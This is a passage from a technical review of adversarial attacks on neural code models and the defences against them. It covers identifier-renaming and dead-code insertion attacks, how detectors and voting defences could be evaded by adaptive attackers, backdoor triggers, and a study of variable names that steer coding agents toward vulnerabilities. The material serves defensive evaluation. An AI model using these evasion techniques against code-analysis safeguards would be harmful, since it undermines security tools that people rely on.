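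Hiding all the names protects against every renaming and needs only one run of the model. Voting over partly erased copies makes sense only if the few names left in each copy raise accuracy enough to justify the smaller radius and the extra runs. The ENBECOME experiments don't compare the two methods.

### Results against attacks

The problems with the proof don't affect the measured attack success rates. The ENBECOME paper tests the method on CodeBERT against MHM, ALERT and CODA, which also changes program structure. It compares ENBECOME with SPACE, which trains on shifted embeddings, and RoPGen, which trains on code whose style has been changed automatically. The table gives the average success rate over the three attacks, recomputed from the individual results.

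| Defence | Defect detection, clean accuracy | Defect detection, attack success | Clone detection, clean accuracy | Clone detection, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 42.4% | 96.7% | 21.5% |
| RoPGen | 63.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% | 5.5% |
| SPACE | 64.2% | 27.3% | 97.1% | 12.5% |
| ENBECOME | 62.2% | 9.7% | 96.7% | 1.3% |

Most printed averages match the individual results to within rounding. The exception is RoPGen on clone detection, where the paper prints an average of 3.52%, but the three results (2.19%, 3.92% and 10.51%) average 5.54%. The abstract also reports a 0.29% drop in accuracy on defect detection, although the table shows a rise from 61.86% to 62.15%.

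The attack success rates appear to count only programs that the model first answered correctly, since an undefended CodeBERT is wrong on 38% of programs even without an attack. If so, ENBECOME raised defect-detection accuracy under attack from about 36% to 56%. CODA's success rate fell from 44.4% to 11.7%, even though the certificate does not cover structural changes.

The developers then tested five models on defect detection with ALERT, including the code language models StarCoder and CodeLlama:

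| Model | Clean accuracy, before / after | Attack success, before / after | Reported radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.3% / 63.1% | 79.1% / 25.5% | 1.43 |
| CodeBERT | 61.9% / 62.2% | 46.8% / 8.7% | 1.85 |
| CodeT5 | 64.2% / 63.6% | 77.9% / 13.3% | 1.61 |
| StarCoder | 50.1% / 49.0% | 86.5% / 30.0% | 1.74 |
| CodeLlama | 48.2% / 45.8% | 68.7% / 28.7% | 1.02 |

Attack success fell by at least 38 points for every model. But StarCoder and CodeLlama were no more accurate than random guessing on this two-way task, so their results show little about whether ENBECOME would protect a language model that does the task well.

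The gains extended to two other datasets. On classification of programming problems, attack success fell from 32.1% to 1.9%. On programs from the contest site CodeChef, it fell from 81.5% to 17.1%, but accuracy also fell by 4.3 points. ENBECOME also weakened backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training to cause a chosen error. It cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from over 96% to 9.3% on clone detection, but 42.3% of them still worked on defect detection.

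### Who was the attacker aiming at?

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* defines adversarial examples as programs that fool the original model, and it doesn't describe an attack that searched for programs that fool the vote. The low success rates therefore seem to show that rewrites aimed at CodeBERT rarely fool a vote over altered copies. Reusing those rewrites is an easier test than running a new attack, as Wen and colleagues found when they ran ALERT again on their retrained models.

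A second experiment suggests that much of the protection comes from disrupting the attacker's finely tuned names. It varied the share of characters that ENBECOME edits in each chosen identifier. ALERT succeeded 47.0% of the time with no editing, 10.2% with 30% of characters edited, and 9.1% with all of them edited. Editing 30% of characters thus gave nearly all the benefit while leaving much of each name in place, so the protection can't depend on the erasure that the proof requires. An attacker who looked for names that still mislead the model after a few character edits might do much better.

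Attacks on a vote can also fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of combining the same network's outputs on masked news articles. Under one attack, accuracy was 42.7% when they averaged the raw scores and 55.1% when they counted votes. They explain that vote counting can mislead attacks that use the model's scores to build up a change step by step. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports that a model with random masking resisted attacks best with a single masked copy and became more vulnerable as the number of copies grew. The paper concludes that most of this model's apparent robustness came from obscuring the information that attackers use.

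Raising the number of copies in ENBECOME from 100 to 1,000 or 10,000 left the ALERT attack's success rate at about 9%. This result would be stronger evidence of robustness if the attack had targeted the vote.

### The cost of 100 copies

ENBECOME adds computation at prediction time instead of during training. On defect detection, a prediction takes 0.72 seconds, compared with 0.015 for SPACE and 0.010 for RoPGen. On clone detection, it takes 1.54 seconds, about a hundred times as long as either.

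Creating the copies takes further time. The developers list this as preparation, 1,328 seconds for 1,000 test programs in defect detection, and compare it with 2,240 seconds of training for SPACE and 141,010 seconds (39 hours) for RoPGen. But training happens once, whereas every new program needs new copies. The two per-program times add up to about two seconds, so SPACE takes less total time after roughly 1,100 programs and RoPGen after about 69,000. ENBECOME's main practical advantage is that it doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it can be used with a model that someone else hosts.

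### Random renaming as an alarm

CodeDenoise also renames identifiers at random and takes a vote, but it uses the vote to detect likely mistakes and offers no certificate. Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising*, designed it mainly to correct ordinary errors. It has three steps:

1. Make as many copies of the program as it has identifiers, and rename one identifier at random in each. If the majority answer on the copies differs from the answer on the original, treat that answer as suspect.
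2. Rank the identifiers in a suspect program by how much attention the model paid to them.
3. Starting at the top of the list, hide each identifier and let a second model suggest a replacement. Stop when the prediction changes. Otherwise, keep the new name if it lowers the model's confidence in the suspect answer, and go on to the next.

In one example, a model classified a bubble sort as a selection sort because of a variable called `a1_selection`. CodeDenoise replaced the name with `count`, and the model gave the right answer.

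Across 18 models, Tian and colleagues' CodeDenoise corrected an average of 21.9% of wrong predictions and spoiled only 0.09% of correct ones, in about half a second per program. It spoils so few because it cleans only the programs its alarm flags. On defect prediction, cleaning every program spoiled 13.3% of correct predictions, compared with 0.28% with the alarm. But the alarm misses many errors, and with a perfect one CodeDenoise would have corrected 40.7% of the wrong predictions on this task instead of 21.1%.

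Using the majority answer directly, as ENBECOME does, corrected only 1.5% of the errors on defect prediction, which is consistent with ENBECOME's almost unchanged clean accuracy. Ordinary mistakes often remain after random renaming, probably because they don't depend on one carefully chosen name. Adversarial mistakes are less likely to remain. In a preliminary test with ALERT, the alarm flagged 90.6% of adversarial examples, and CodeDenoise repaired 56.2% of them.

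CodeDenoise couldn't use the certificate even if it erased names instead of replacing them. With seven identifiers and one erased, six stay visible, and the certificate guarantees nothing at $k=6$.

### Certified answers can be wrong

Even a valid certificate is weaker evidence of security than its name suggests. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. It doesn't show that the current answer is correct or that nobody has already attacked the input. A useless classifier that gave every input the same label, with a steady vote of 75%, would still get a certificate for every input.

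The same can happen to an attacked program. Suppose an attacker renames all seven identifiers in the earlier program, with one visible in each copy, so that every copy gets the wrong answer. The vote is unanimous, and the wrong answer qualifies for a certificate against three further renamings. ENBECOME's algorithm avoids this in experiments by reporting a radius only when the vote matches the known correct answer, but in real use the correct answer isn't known in advance.

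Certificates can also help an attacker. An attacker who knows the radius can skip attacks that make too few changes to succeed and try ones that make more. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that organisations may neglect other protections because of the word "guarantee", which would make certification a form of "security theater". They acknowledge the argument that partial protection is better than none, but think the way researchers present certificates makes overconfidence likely.

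For code, the main difficulty is justifying a limit on the number of changes. If an attacker can rename at most two identifiers, and the program the model receives has a valid radius of two or more, then the model would have given the same answer on the original. There is some reason to expect such a limit in image recognition, because large changes are easier to see. But consistent renaming preserves a program's behaviour however many names it changes, and an attacker who controls the source can rename every local variable with almost no effort. A reviewer might notice strange names, but nothing in the program limits how many the attacker can change.

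## Does robustness to one attack carry over to others?

Retraining a model on adversarial examples does not guarantee that it will resist other attacks, whereas a certificate covers every attack within its stated set. The retrained model may resist ALERT but still fail against a better search over the same variable names, or against an attack that inserts code instead of renaming variables.

Studies often discuss these problems together with the separate question of whether an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. Such transfer matters to an attacker who can't query the target, but it is weak evidence of how well a defence works, because examples can fail to transfer even between two undefended models.

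The five-change attacks on models trained against single changes don't settle the matter either, because they reused the training transformations.

### Saved examples and fresh attacks

Most of the evidence comes from attacking the original model, saving the rewritten programs that fool it, retraining the model, and counting how many of the saved programs still fool it. Attacking the retrained model from scratch takes more work and usually shows that it is less robust than the first test suggests.

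Suppose an attacker may rename one variable in each of ten programs to `len`, `key` or `tmp`. The original model gives a wrong answer on all ten programs with `len`, and on six of them with `key`. The attack tries the names in order and saves the first version that succeeds, so all ten saved programs contain `len`. If retraining teaches the model to ignore `len` and changes nothing else, none of the saved programs fools it, and the defence looks perfect. But a new attack on the retrained model fails with `len`, moves on to `key`, and succeeds on six of the ten programs.

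The saved set also leaves out every program on which the first attack failed, so the attack's success rate on the set is 100% before retraining and can only stay there or fall. The test therefore can't detect whether retraining made the model worse on the programs left out.

Wen and colleagues ran both tests, each time using the attack that had generated the training examples. The gap they found for ALERT also appeared for other search methods. RNNS first tries a set of replacement names on each variable to find which variables matter most, then renames them in that order. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates whole sets of replacements. The table gives average success rates over three models and four tasks.

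| Attack | Before retraining | After, saved examples | After, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 37.8% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| RNNS | 46.6% | 24.4% | 35.0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 50.6% | 22.9% | 42.9% |

On saved examples, the retrained models seem to resist all three attacks about equally well. When the attacks were rerun against these models, the genetic algorithm regained 20 of the 28 points it had lost, while MHM regained fewer than 5 of its 14. On vulnerability detection, greedy search, which takes the best replacement at each step, and beam search, which keeps several partial solutions, succeeded more often after retraining than before, at 62% and 65% respectively.

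Testing on saved examples measures whether examples made for one model also fool the same network with new weights. Wen and colleagues measured how often examples transfer between different undefended models. Depending on the attack, an average of 24% to 33% of the examples that fooled CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT or CodeT5 also fooled another of the three. Swapping one undefended model for another would therefore stop about 70% of the saved examples, though a fresh attack on the new model might succeed as often as before.

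A retrained model starts from the old weights, so it probably keeps more of the old weaknesses than a different model would. It should therefore be compared with a model that gets the same amount of extra training on ordinary programs. The three studies behind most of the cross-attack results below lack this comparison, so some of the improvement they report may come from the weight changes that any extra training causes.

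### A different search over the same names

Even on undefended models, a program that survives one search may not survive another that draws on the same kind of names. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BeamAttack, which uses CodeBERT to suggest natural names, much as ALERT does. BeamAttack starts with variables in the statements that matter most for the task, such as `for` loops in clone detection, and chooses replacements by beam search. Against CodeBERT on a standard clone-detection dataset, it succeeded 22.4% of the time, compared with 14.5% for ALERT, so it must have succeeded on some programs where ALERT failed.

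Wen and colleagues found a larger effect when they combined searches. On vulnerability detection, beam search succeeded on 62.2% of programs and MHM on 62.0%, but using both raised the total to 81.6%. MHM therefore succeeded on about half of the programs where beam search failed. On identifying a program's author, adding MHM to beam search raised the success rate by only one percentage point.

Yang and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on defended models by retraining CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on ALERT's adversarial examples, then running them on saved examples from ALERT and MHM. MHM was limited to ALERT's candidate names, so the two attacks differed only in how they searched. The table gives the share of saved examples that still fooled each retrained model.

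| Model and task | ALERT | MHM, same names |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 11.9% | 19.5% |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 11.0% | 19.2% |
| CodeBERT, clone detection | 12.7% | 40.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT, clone detection | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| CodeBERT, author identification | 12.6% | 36.1% |
| GraphCodeBERT, author identification | 3.8% | 1.3% |

The defence carried over well on vulnerability detection and poorly on clone detection. In five of the six rows, MHM's examples were harder to defend against than ALERT's, although MHM had been the weaker attack on the original models. This may be because ALERT renames fewer variables, so MHM's programs differ more from the originals and from ALERT's training examples.

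Yang and colleagues also tested examples from the greedy search that ALERT runs first. The results were within about four points of those for ALERT itself, which is unsurprising because ALERT uses its genetic algorithm only when the greedy search fails.

### A different kind of rewrite

To check whether robustness carries over from one kind of rewrite to another, a study has to retrain a model on the first and test it on the second. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) did this in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Models of Code via Code Difference Reduction* with CODA, an attack that combines restructuring with renaming. CODA looks for programs that resemble the one under attack but belong to the class the model considers second most likely. It then makes the attacked program look more like them without changing its behaviour.

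In one example, the model correctly labelled a C function `sort` with 96.5% confidence. CODA changed the function's `for` loops to `while` loops and renamed `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`, following the style of a function that checks for palindromes. The model then labelled the sorting function `palindrome` with 90.9% confidence.

Tian and colleagues compared CODA with ALERT, which only renames variables, and with CARROT, which can rename identifiers and insert dead code. They split the test programs in half, using adversarial examples from one half for retraining and saving those from the other half for the test. The table gives the share of saved examples that still fooled the retrained models, averaged over CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on five classification tasks.

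| Retrained on | Tested on CARROT | Tested on ALERT | Tested on CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT | 40.2% | 46.7% | 46.3% |
| ALERT | 52.0% | 40.1% | 39.1% |
| CODA | 36.4% | 33.0% | 23.3% |

Retraining on CODA gave the best average result against all three attacks and changed clean accuracy by less than a point. This advantage may come from the strength of the attack rather than from training on several kinds of rewrite at once. CODA succeeded against about 73% of programs, while the averages for CARROT and ALERT were between 38% and 47%. Each attack contributed one example per program whether or not it succeeded, so CODA's training set contained more programs that had fooled the model.

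Renaming also accounts for most of CODA's success. Against CodeBERT, the attack's success rate fell from 73.0% to 62.7% without restructuring and to 35.1% without renaming. Tian and colleagues did not retrain models on renaming and restructuring separately, so the benefit of combining them in training remains unclear.

The results also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In clone detection, CodeBERT retrained on CARROT failed on 17% of CARROT's saved examples but on 61% of CODA's. In vulnerability detection, the retrained models still failed on 61% to 88% of examples, whichever attacks were used for training and testing.

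*Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* provides a cleaner comparison because its attack, GraphCodeAttack, inserts code without changing existing names. The attack looks for syntax-tree patterns that are common in one class of program and rare in others. A language model fills in the details, and the attack inserts the resulting code where it will never run, for example behind a condition that begins with `false &&`.

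The study retrained models on programs with these patterns inserted at random and compared them with the retrained models that Yang and colleagues had published. The table again gives the share of saved examples that still worked. ALERT made the renamed programs, and GraphCodeAttack made the programs with inserted code.

| Model and task | Trained on renaming, tested on renaming | Trained on renaming, tested on insertion | Trained on insertion, tested on insertion | Trained on insertion, tested on renaming |
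|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, author identification | 12.6% | 39.3% | 23.4% | 19.1% |
| GraphCodeBERT, author identification | 3.8% | 97.3% | 58.6% | 8.6% |
| CodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 11.9% | 42.1% | 39.5% | 26.4% |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 11.0% | 41.8% | 40.1% | 21.1% |
| CodeBERT, clone detection | 8.1% | 6.6% | 3.3% | 8.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT, clone detection | 9.0% | 8.6% | 7.4% | 9.1% |

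The clearest failure of robustness to carry over is GraphCodeBERT on author identification. After training on renamed programs, it handled almost all of ALERT's renamed examples but almost none of those with inserted code. Training on inserted code protected it much better against renaming, possibly because inserted code adds new names as well as new statements.

On vulnerability detection, models trained on renaming resisted inserted code almost as well as models trained on inserted code. The defence may be general, or extra training of any kind may change many answers on this task, where the original models were right only 64% of the time. Testing a model retrained on unaltered programs would help separate the two explanations.

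Individual figures in these tables may be unreliable, because the studies disagree where they overlap. After training on ALERT's examples, GraphCodeBERT failed on 97.5% of CARROT's examples for author identification in the GraphCodeAttack study, but on 32.9% in Tian and colleagues' study. The test set has only 132 programs, and the GraphCodeAttack study used only CARROT's random renaming.

The amount of training data may also matter as much as the choice of attack. For vulnerability detection, Yang and colleagues made their training examples from a set of 21,854 programs, and ALERT's own examples fooled the retrained CodeBERT 11.9% of the time. Tian and colleagues used half of a test set of 2,732, and the rate was 73.7%.

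Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models*, report that their methods of countering different structural attacks generalise. But only one of their attacks, which replaces a function's name, resembles those above. Another deletes a random part of the syntax tree, which can change what the program does. Two more reorder the program's tokens to follow a walk through the tree, which usually produces invalid code. On translation between Java and C#, replacing the function's name lowered CodeT5's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 82.0 to 78.1, while one of the reorderings lowered it to 8.7.

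Recovering from such damage is a different task from recognising equivalent programs. Chen and colleagues also chose their changes at random instead of searching for the worst one, so their training is closer to data augmentation than to min-max adversarial training.

### What the retrained models may have learned

Different attacks may exploit the same weakness in a model, such as relying on identifier names more than on what the code does. Training against one attack would then help against the others. Alternatively, a model may memorise the substitute names it saw in training and remain sensitive to other names. Memorisation can look like general robustness when the test attacks draw on the same list of names as the training attack.

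Two of the studies tested the same retrained models on vulnerability detection, so their results help compare these explanations. After training on ALERT's examples, CodeBERT failed on 11.9% of ALERT's saved programs, 19.5% of MHM's, which used the same candidate names, and 46.4% of those from CARROT's random renaming. The figures for GraphCodeBERT were 11.0%, 19.2% and 47.6%. Compared with ALERT, the failure rate was about eight points higher for MHM, which changed the search, and about 35 points higher for CARROT. All three attacks only rename variables, so a model that had stopped relying on names should have handled them about equally well.

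However, CARROT's examples may be harder. Even models retrained on CARROT itself failed on 48.6% and 43.7% of its examples. The GraphCodeAttack study suggests that CARROT changes names more drastically because they don't have to look natural. Memorisation could also explain the result, since random names come from a larger pool and those in the training examples may seldom appear in the tests. Wen and colleagues similarly conjecture, about their own results, that an attacker can always find names the model did not learn well.

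Some results fit the idea of a shared habit better. On author identification, CodeBERT failed on 74.7% of CARROT's examples after training on CARROT but on only 32.2% after training on ALERT. Memorising ALERT's names would not obviously help against random names. But GraphCodeBERT's failure on inserted code shows that a model can learn to handle one attack's renamings very well without becoming robust in general.

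Robustness to one renaming attack may carry over to another because the model has memorised names that both attacks use, or because it has learned to rely less on names. The evidence favours the first explanation but does not rule out the second. An experimenter could test this directly by splitting a list of names in two, training on one half, and running a fresh attack with the other. If the model had learned to rely less on names, it should resist both halves about equally well.

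### Examples that fool more than one model

*A Small Leak Sinks All* (Li and Tang, 2025) reports success rates of up to 64% against large language models for code, using adversarial examples made with older models as substitutes. The paper's method, HABITAT, inserts unreachable branches, loops that never run, unused variables, uncalled functions, comments, or statements that print an empty string. It learns which insertion to choose at each position, favouring those that have worked well while still testing others.

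The 64% figure comes from one language model, CodeLlama-7B, on one task. Across both tasks, StarCoder's rates ranged from 3% to 10%, and StarCoder2-3B's from 7% to 26%.

Li and Tang also tested the language models on a different task. They had made the examples for finding defects and identifying authors, but they showed each language model the original and altered programs and asked whether the two were functionally equivalent, ignoring comments and unused code. They counted a "no" as a successful attack. They report no control with unaltered pairs, so a model that often answered no for other reasons would look vulnerable. The results show that CodeLlama-7B often failed to recognise equivalent programs, but they don't show that an attack on a defect detector transfers to it.

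Wen and colleagues' test on GPT-3.5 has a similar problem. In their example prompt, they show the model a function and a copy with one parameter renamed to `IXSfZ`, then ask whether the same person wrote both. Given the strange name, "no" might be a reasonable answer. They report success rates of up to 49%, using ten examples for each combination of attack and source model.

In HABITAT's tests on the older models, unreachable branches and loops worked against CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. The models differed in which positions in the program mattered most, and the correlation between these positions was below 0.1 for most pairs of models. Reusing attack experience from other models helped very little. On defect detection, adding experience from both of the other models changed the average success rate by +0.05 points for CodeBERT, +0.50 for CodeT5 and −0.63 for UniXcoder. The models thus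 share a weakness to some kinds of inserted code, but an attacker gains little by copying the details of an attack from one model to another.

Li and Tang suggest that adversarial examples transfer better between models with similar internal representations. By their measure, CodeT5 is much closer to CodeLlama than CodeBERT is. But they compare the raw numbers each network computes for a program, and the same position in two separately trained networks' outputs doesn't necessarily represent the same feature. Their results also don't consistently follow the measure. Of the three older models, CodeT5 produced examples with the highest success rate against CodeLlama on author identification (41.6%) but the lowest on defect detection (55.6%).

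## Do the defences survive attackers who know about them?

Rerunning an attack on a retrained model, as Wen and colleagues did, tests the model's new weights. But many defences also add something around the model, such as a step that repairs names, a vote over altered copies or an option to abstain. Attacks designed for ordinary models don't account for these additions. A defence that has never been tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed to account for them, may look strong only because the attacks used were weak. Researchers in image recognition learned this by breaking many published defences.

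### Masked gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine image defences from a single conference, all of which their developers claimed were robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masking the gradient, which made it useless for finding adversarial examples but left the examples in place. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

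Some of these defences clean the image before the network sees it. If $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ the network, the attacker needs the gradient of $f(g(x))$, and many cleaning steps have no usable gradient. But a cleaned image looks much like the original, so Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step as usual and then computed the gradient as if it had changed nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\ \approx\ \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

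PixelDefend replaces an image with a similar but more typical one. Its accuracy under attack was 46% in its developers' tests but fell to 9% against this attack.

A tool that replaces suspicious names also leaves most of the program unchanged, so the same approximation might work. An attacker who doesn't use gradients can run each candidate program through the tool and the model together. A zero gradient doesn't always indicate masking, though. If a tool hides every variable name, the gradient with respect to names is zero because the names have no effect on the model's output.

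Other defences alter the input at random. The developers of one, which resizes and pads each image randomly, reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random alterations $t$,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))]=\mathbb{E}_t[\nabla f(t(x))],$$

and accuracy fell to zero.

ENBECOME votes over 100 randomly edited copies of a program, so an adaptive test would judge each candidate name by its average effect over many copies. At about two seconds per program, testing 1,000 candidates would take more than half an hour. Athalye and colleagues argue that evaluators shouldn't count this kind of added attack time as protection. If two defences are equally robust but one takes ten times as long to attack, they write, "the robustness has not increased".

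Training against a weak attack can also leave a model vulnerable to stronger ones. One defence combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding pixels, and had 80% accuracy under its developers' attack. Its accuracy fell to 30% under a stronger attack because the network had learned to resist only the weaker one. Adversarial training without the encoding had about 50% accuracy under the stronger attack. The same could happen to code models that train on a few random rewrites or on one tool's adversarial examples. Ordinary adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't mask gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower its accuracy below what its developers had claimed.

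### Warning signs in code

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be masking gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without gradients work better than attacks with them.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't help the attacker.
- An attacker with no limit on the size of the change still sometimes fails.

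If an unlimited attack on an image classifier fails, that is a sign of gradient masking, because the attacker can replace the whole image. This sign doesn't carry over to code, where an attacker can only make changes that leave the correct answer the same. For example, a model that never sees identifier names resists any number of renamings without masking its gradients.

The other signs are useful for code and can reveal a weak search. When Yefet and colleagues tried to force code2vec to predict particular labels, they compared their gradient attack with a simple count of which variable names occur with which labels in the training data. Counting worked better for four of the ten labels. For the label `run`, the gradient attack failed on 51.5% of programs and the counting attack on 40.9%. This model had no defence, so the gradient attack's higher failure rate came from a weak search. But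 they report results for their defences only under the gradient attack.

Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a defence is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network. They warn that the checks don't cover every case of gradient masking, although researchers had begun to treat them as sufficient.

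### Adaptive tests can also be too weak

By 2020, most developers of image defences tested them with some kind of adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen defences they chose for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost all of which had been tested this way. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own.

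One of the thirteen was a detector that added random noise to an image and measured how the network's scores changed, assuming that noise would affect adversarial images more than ordinary ones. Its developers had tested it with an attack that averaged over the noise, and claimed that it detected 71.4% of adversarial images. Ordinary attacks tend to produce images that the network classifies with unusual confidence or that lie unusually close to the boundary between two classes. Tramèr and colleagues kept the averaging but looked for images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught none of them.

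Tian and colleagues' CodeDenoise depends on a similar assumption, because it flags inputs for which randomly renaming identifiers changes the model's answer. It caught most of ALERT's adversarial examples, but ALERT stops searching once the model makes a mistake, so many of these examples probably lie close to the model's decision boundary. A harder test would use adversarial examples whose wrong answers persist under random renaming.

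Attacks on models that can abstain need a similar change of goal, because a search that only lowers the probability of the correct label may make the model abstain. One search should look for inputs that make the model output a wrong label. If abstention would also help the attacker, a separate search should look for inputs that make the model abstain.

Tramèr and colleagues also criticise a test that is common for code models. It tries a defence only on adversarial examples made for the undefended network, so it doesn't involve an attack on the defence itself. The only evidence presented for one image defence was that its cleaning step repaired such examples.

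### Two versions of the same result

Bielik and Vechev first released their work on type inference in February 2020, with a model that had 88% accuracy and 84% robustness. The August version reports almost the same accuracy but much lower robustness.

| | February 2020 | August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the main model | 88% | 87.7% |
| Robustness of the main model | 84% | 67.0% |
| Robustness of an undefended LSTM | 4.2% | 44.9% |
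| Programs in the dataset | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The August version keeps the same metric but changes the attack. The new attack covers more kinds of rewrite, including new function parameters and arguments, array accesses and dead code, and makes 1,300 attempts on each sample.

A broader attack could explain why the main model's robustness fell by 17 points, but it can't explain why the undefended LSTM's rose by 40. If the new attack tried everything the old one did and more, no model could do better against it on the same samples. Something else must have changed, such as the samples, the training of the networks, or the way the attack searched, but the two texts don't show which. The number of programs stayed the same, but the programs themselves or the positions tested within them may have differed. A different mix of labels could have had a large effect, given how much the catch-all label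 can raise these scores.

The August revision changes the conclusion as well as the score, and its figures are the ones to cite. In February, the main model was about 80 points more robust than the undefended LSTM. In August, it was 22 points more robust than the LSTM and 15 points more robust than an undefended network of the same design.

### Detecting names that look out of place

Yefet and colleagues' outlier detection is a defence for code2vec that needs no retraining. It looks for the variable whose embedding is farthest from the average of the other names and constants in the function. If $e(v)$ is the embedding of $v$ and $n$ is the number of names and constants, it selects

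$$z^*=\arg\max_z\ \Big\lVert \frac1n\sum_{v\neq z}e(v)-e(z)\Big\rVert .$$

If the distance exceeds a threshold $\sigma$, the defence replaces that variable with `UNK`; otherwise it leaves the program unchanged. Lowering $\sigma$ blocks more attacks but hides useful names more often. Yefet and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 2.7 using validation data.

With this threshold, the share of correct labels that survived the renaming attack rose from 6.0% to 74.4%, while F1 on ordinary code fell only from 100 to 97.9. Adversarial training did worse on both measures.

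Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker had access to the model but not to the defence, so their attack chose names without checking whether the detector would flag them. An attacker who knew the threshold could discard any name that exceeded it and keep looking. They report no test against such an attacker, so 74.4% is an upper bound on robustness in that case.

The results for particular target labels suggest that some harmful names already get past outlier detection. When the attacker wanted the label `mergeFrom`, detection raised the share of failed attacks from 10.4% to almost 100%. For `load`, it raised the share only from 55.7% to 60.3%. The detector also replaces at most one variable per program, which suits an attack that renames only one. If an attacker renamed two, at least one of the new names would remain, however strange it looked.

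*A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (2023) suggests that an attacker would lose little by keeping to plausible names. Its attack, RNNS, normally limits how long a new name can be and how much it can differ from the old one. Removing both limits raised the success rate by only about 2 to 8 points. This result doesn't predict how code2vec would do, because the experiments used other models and a name that resembles the old one may still be far from the other names in the function.

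*NameTrap* (2026) shows that a variable name's meaning can matter more than its strangeness. It tested whether variable names could steer six coding agents towards security vulnerabilities. Names chosen with a particular type of vulnerability in mind succeeded an average of 31.1% of the time, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. For the agent Aider, the figures were 56%, 20% and 8%. Testing only random names would have greatly underestimated the risk. The experiment didn't include an outlier detector, but one might miss names chosen for their meaning, since they needn't look out of place.

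### What the main defences have faced

The table lists the attacks that researchers have run against the main defences. "Fresh" again means that the attack searched against the defended model.

| Defence | Attack and search budget | Rewrites tested | Did the attack take account of the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of code2vec (Yefet and colleagues) | Gradient search, two names at each of two steps | One renamed variable or one added declaration | Yes, fresh |
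| Training on the worst sketch (Ramakrishnan and colleagues) | Gradient search over all 8 single changes, or 10 to 50 sampled sequences of five | The eight transformations used in training | Yes, fresh |
| CLAWSAT (Jia and colleagues) | Gradient search at one to five places | Renaming and inserted statements | Yes, fresh |
| SPACE (Li and colleagues) | ALERT and MHM | Renaming | Fresh, but without gradients |
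| Fine-tuning on ALERT's examples | Saved examples at first, later RNNS and other searches | Mostly renaming | Fresh in later studies |
| Abstention with smaller graphs (Bielik and Vechev) | 1,300 random attempts per sample | Renaming, changed constants and added code | No search aimed at the abstention rule |
| Outlier detection (Yefet and colleagues) | Same gradient search as for code2vec above | One renamed variable or one added declaration | No, by assumption |
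| EP-Shield (Mu and colleagues) | Existing renaming attacks | Renaming | No, the attacks ignored its naturalness score |
| ENBECOME | ALERT, MHM and CODA | Renaming and some restructuring | No attack on the vote described |
| CodeDenoise (Tian and colleagues) | ALERT, in a preliminary test | Renaming | No attack on the alarm reported |
| Hiding all variable names | No search needed for renaming | Renaming and one added declaration | Proof for renaming, no broad test of added code |

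Running a fresh attack on an adversarially trained model is a reasonable adaptive test, because the trained weights are the whole defence. The main doubt is whether the attack's search was strong enough. Most defences that add a separate component have not been tested against an attack on that component. These defences, which include abstention, EP-Shield and ENBECOME, report some of the most impressive results, but those results are hard to compare with the ones for adversarial training, which come from harder tests.

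*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) describes EliBadCode, a defence that reconstructs the hidden trigger an attacker has planted in a model. Its search starts from a trigger of five tokens, so its developers tested it against an attacker who knew this and used triggers of up to ten. The defence remained effective overall but became weaker as the triggers grew. At ten tokens, 9.2% of attacks on clone detection still succeeded. An outside team might have found a better attack.

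### A sound evaluation

The recommendations of Athalye and colleagues and of Tramèr and colleagues, together with the experience from code models, suggest the following procedure:

1. State which rewrites the attacker may use and how many, and check that they preserve the correct answer. Say what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues would always reveal the model's architecture and training method and allow queries.
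2. Attack the complete system, including any preprocessing, vote or abstention rule. If the defence is random, average over its random choices, but don't let the attacker see them in advance.
3. Match the attack's goal to the defence. For a detector or a model that abstains, an attack should count as successful only if the wrong answer gets through.
4. Run several kinds of search, including random search and a simple method without gradients. Increase the budget until the results level off, and publish the results at each budget.
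5. Count a program as robust only if the model survives every attack on it. If one attack breaks programs 1 to 3 out of ten and another breaks programs 3 to 5, each leaves 70% robust accuracy, but together they leave 50%.
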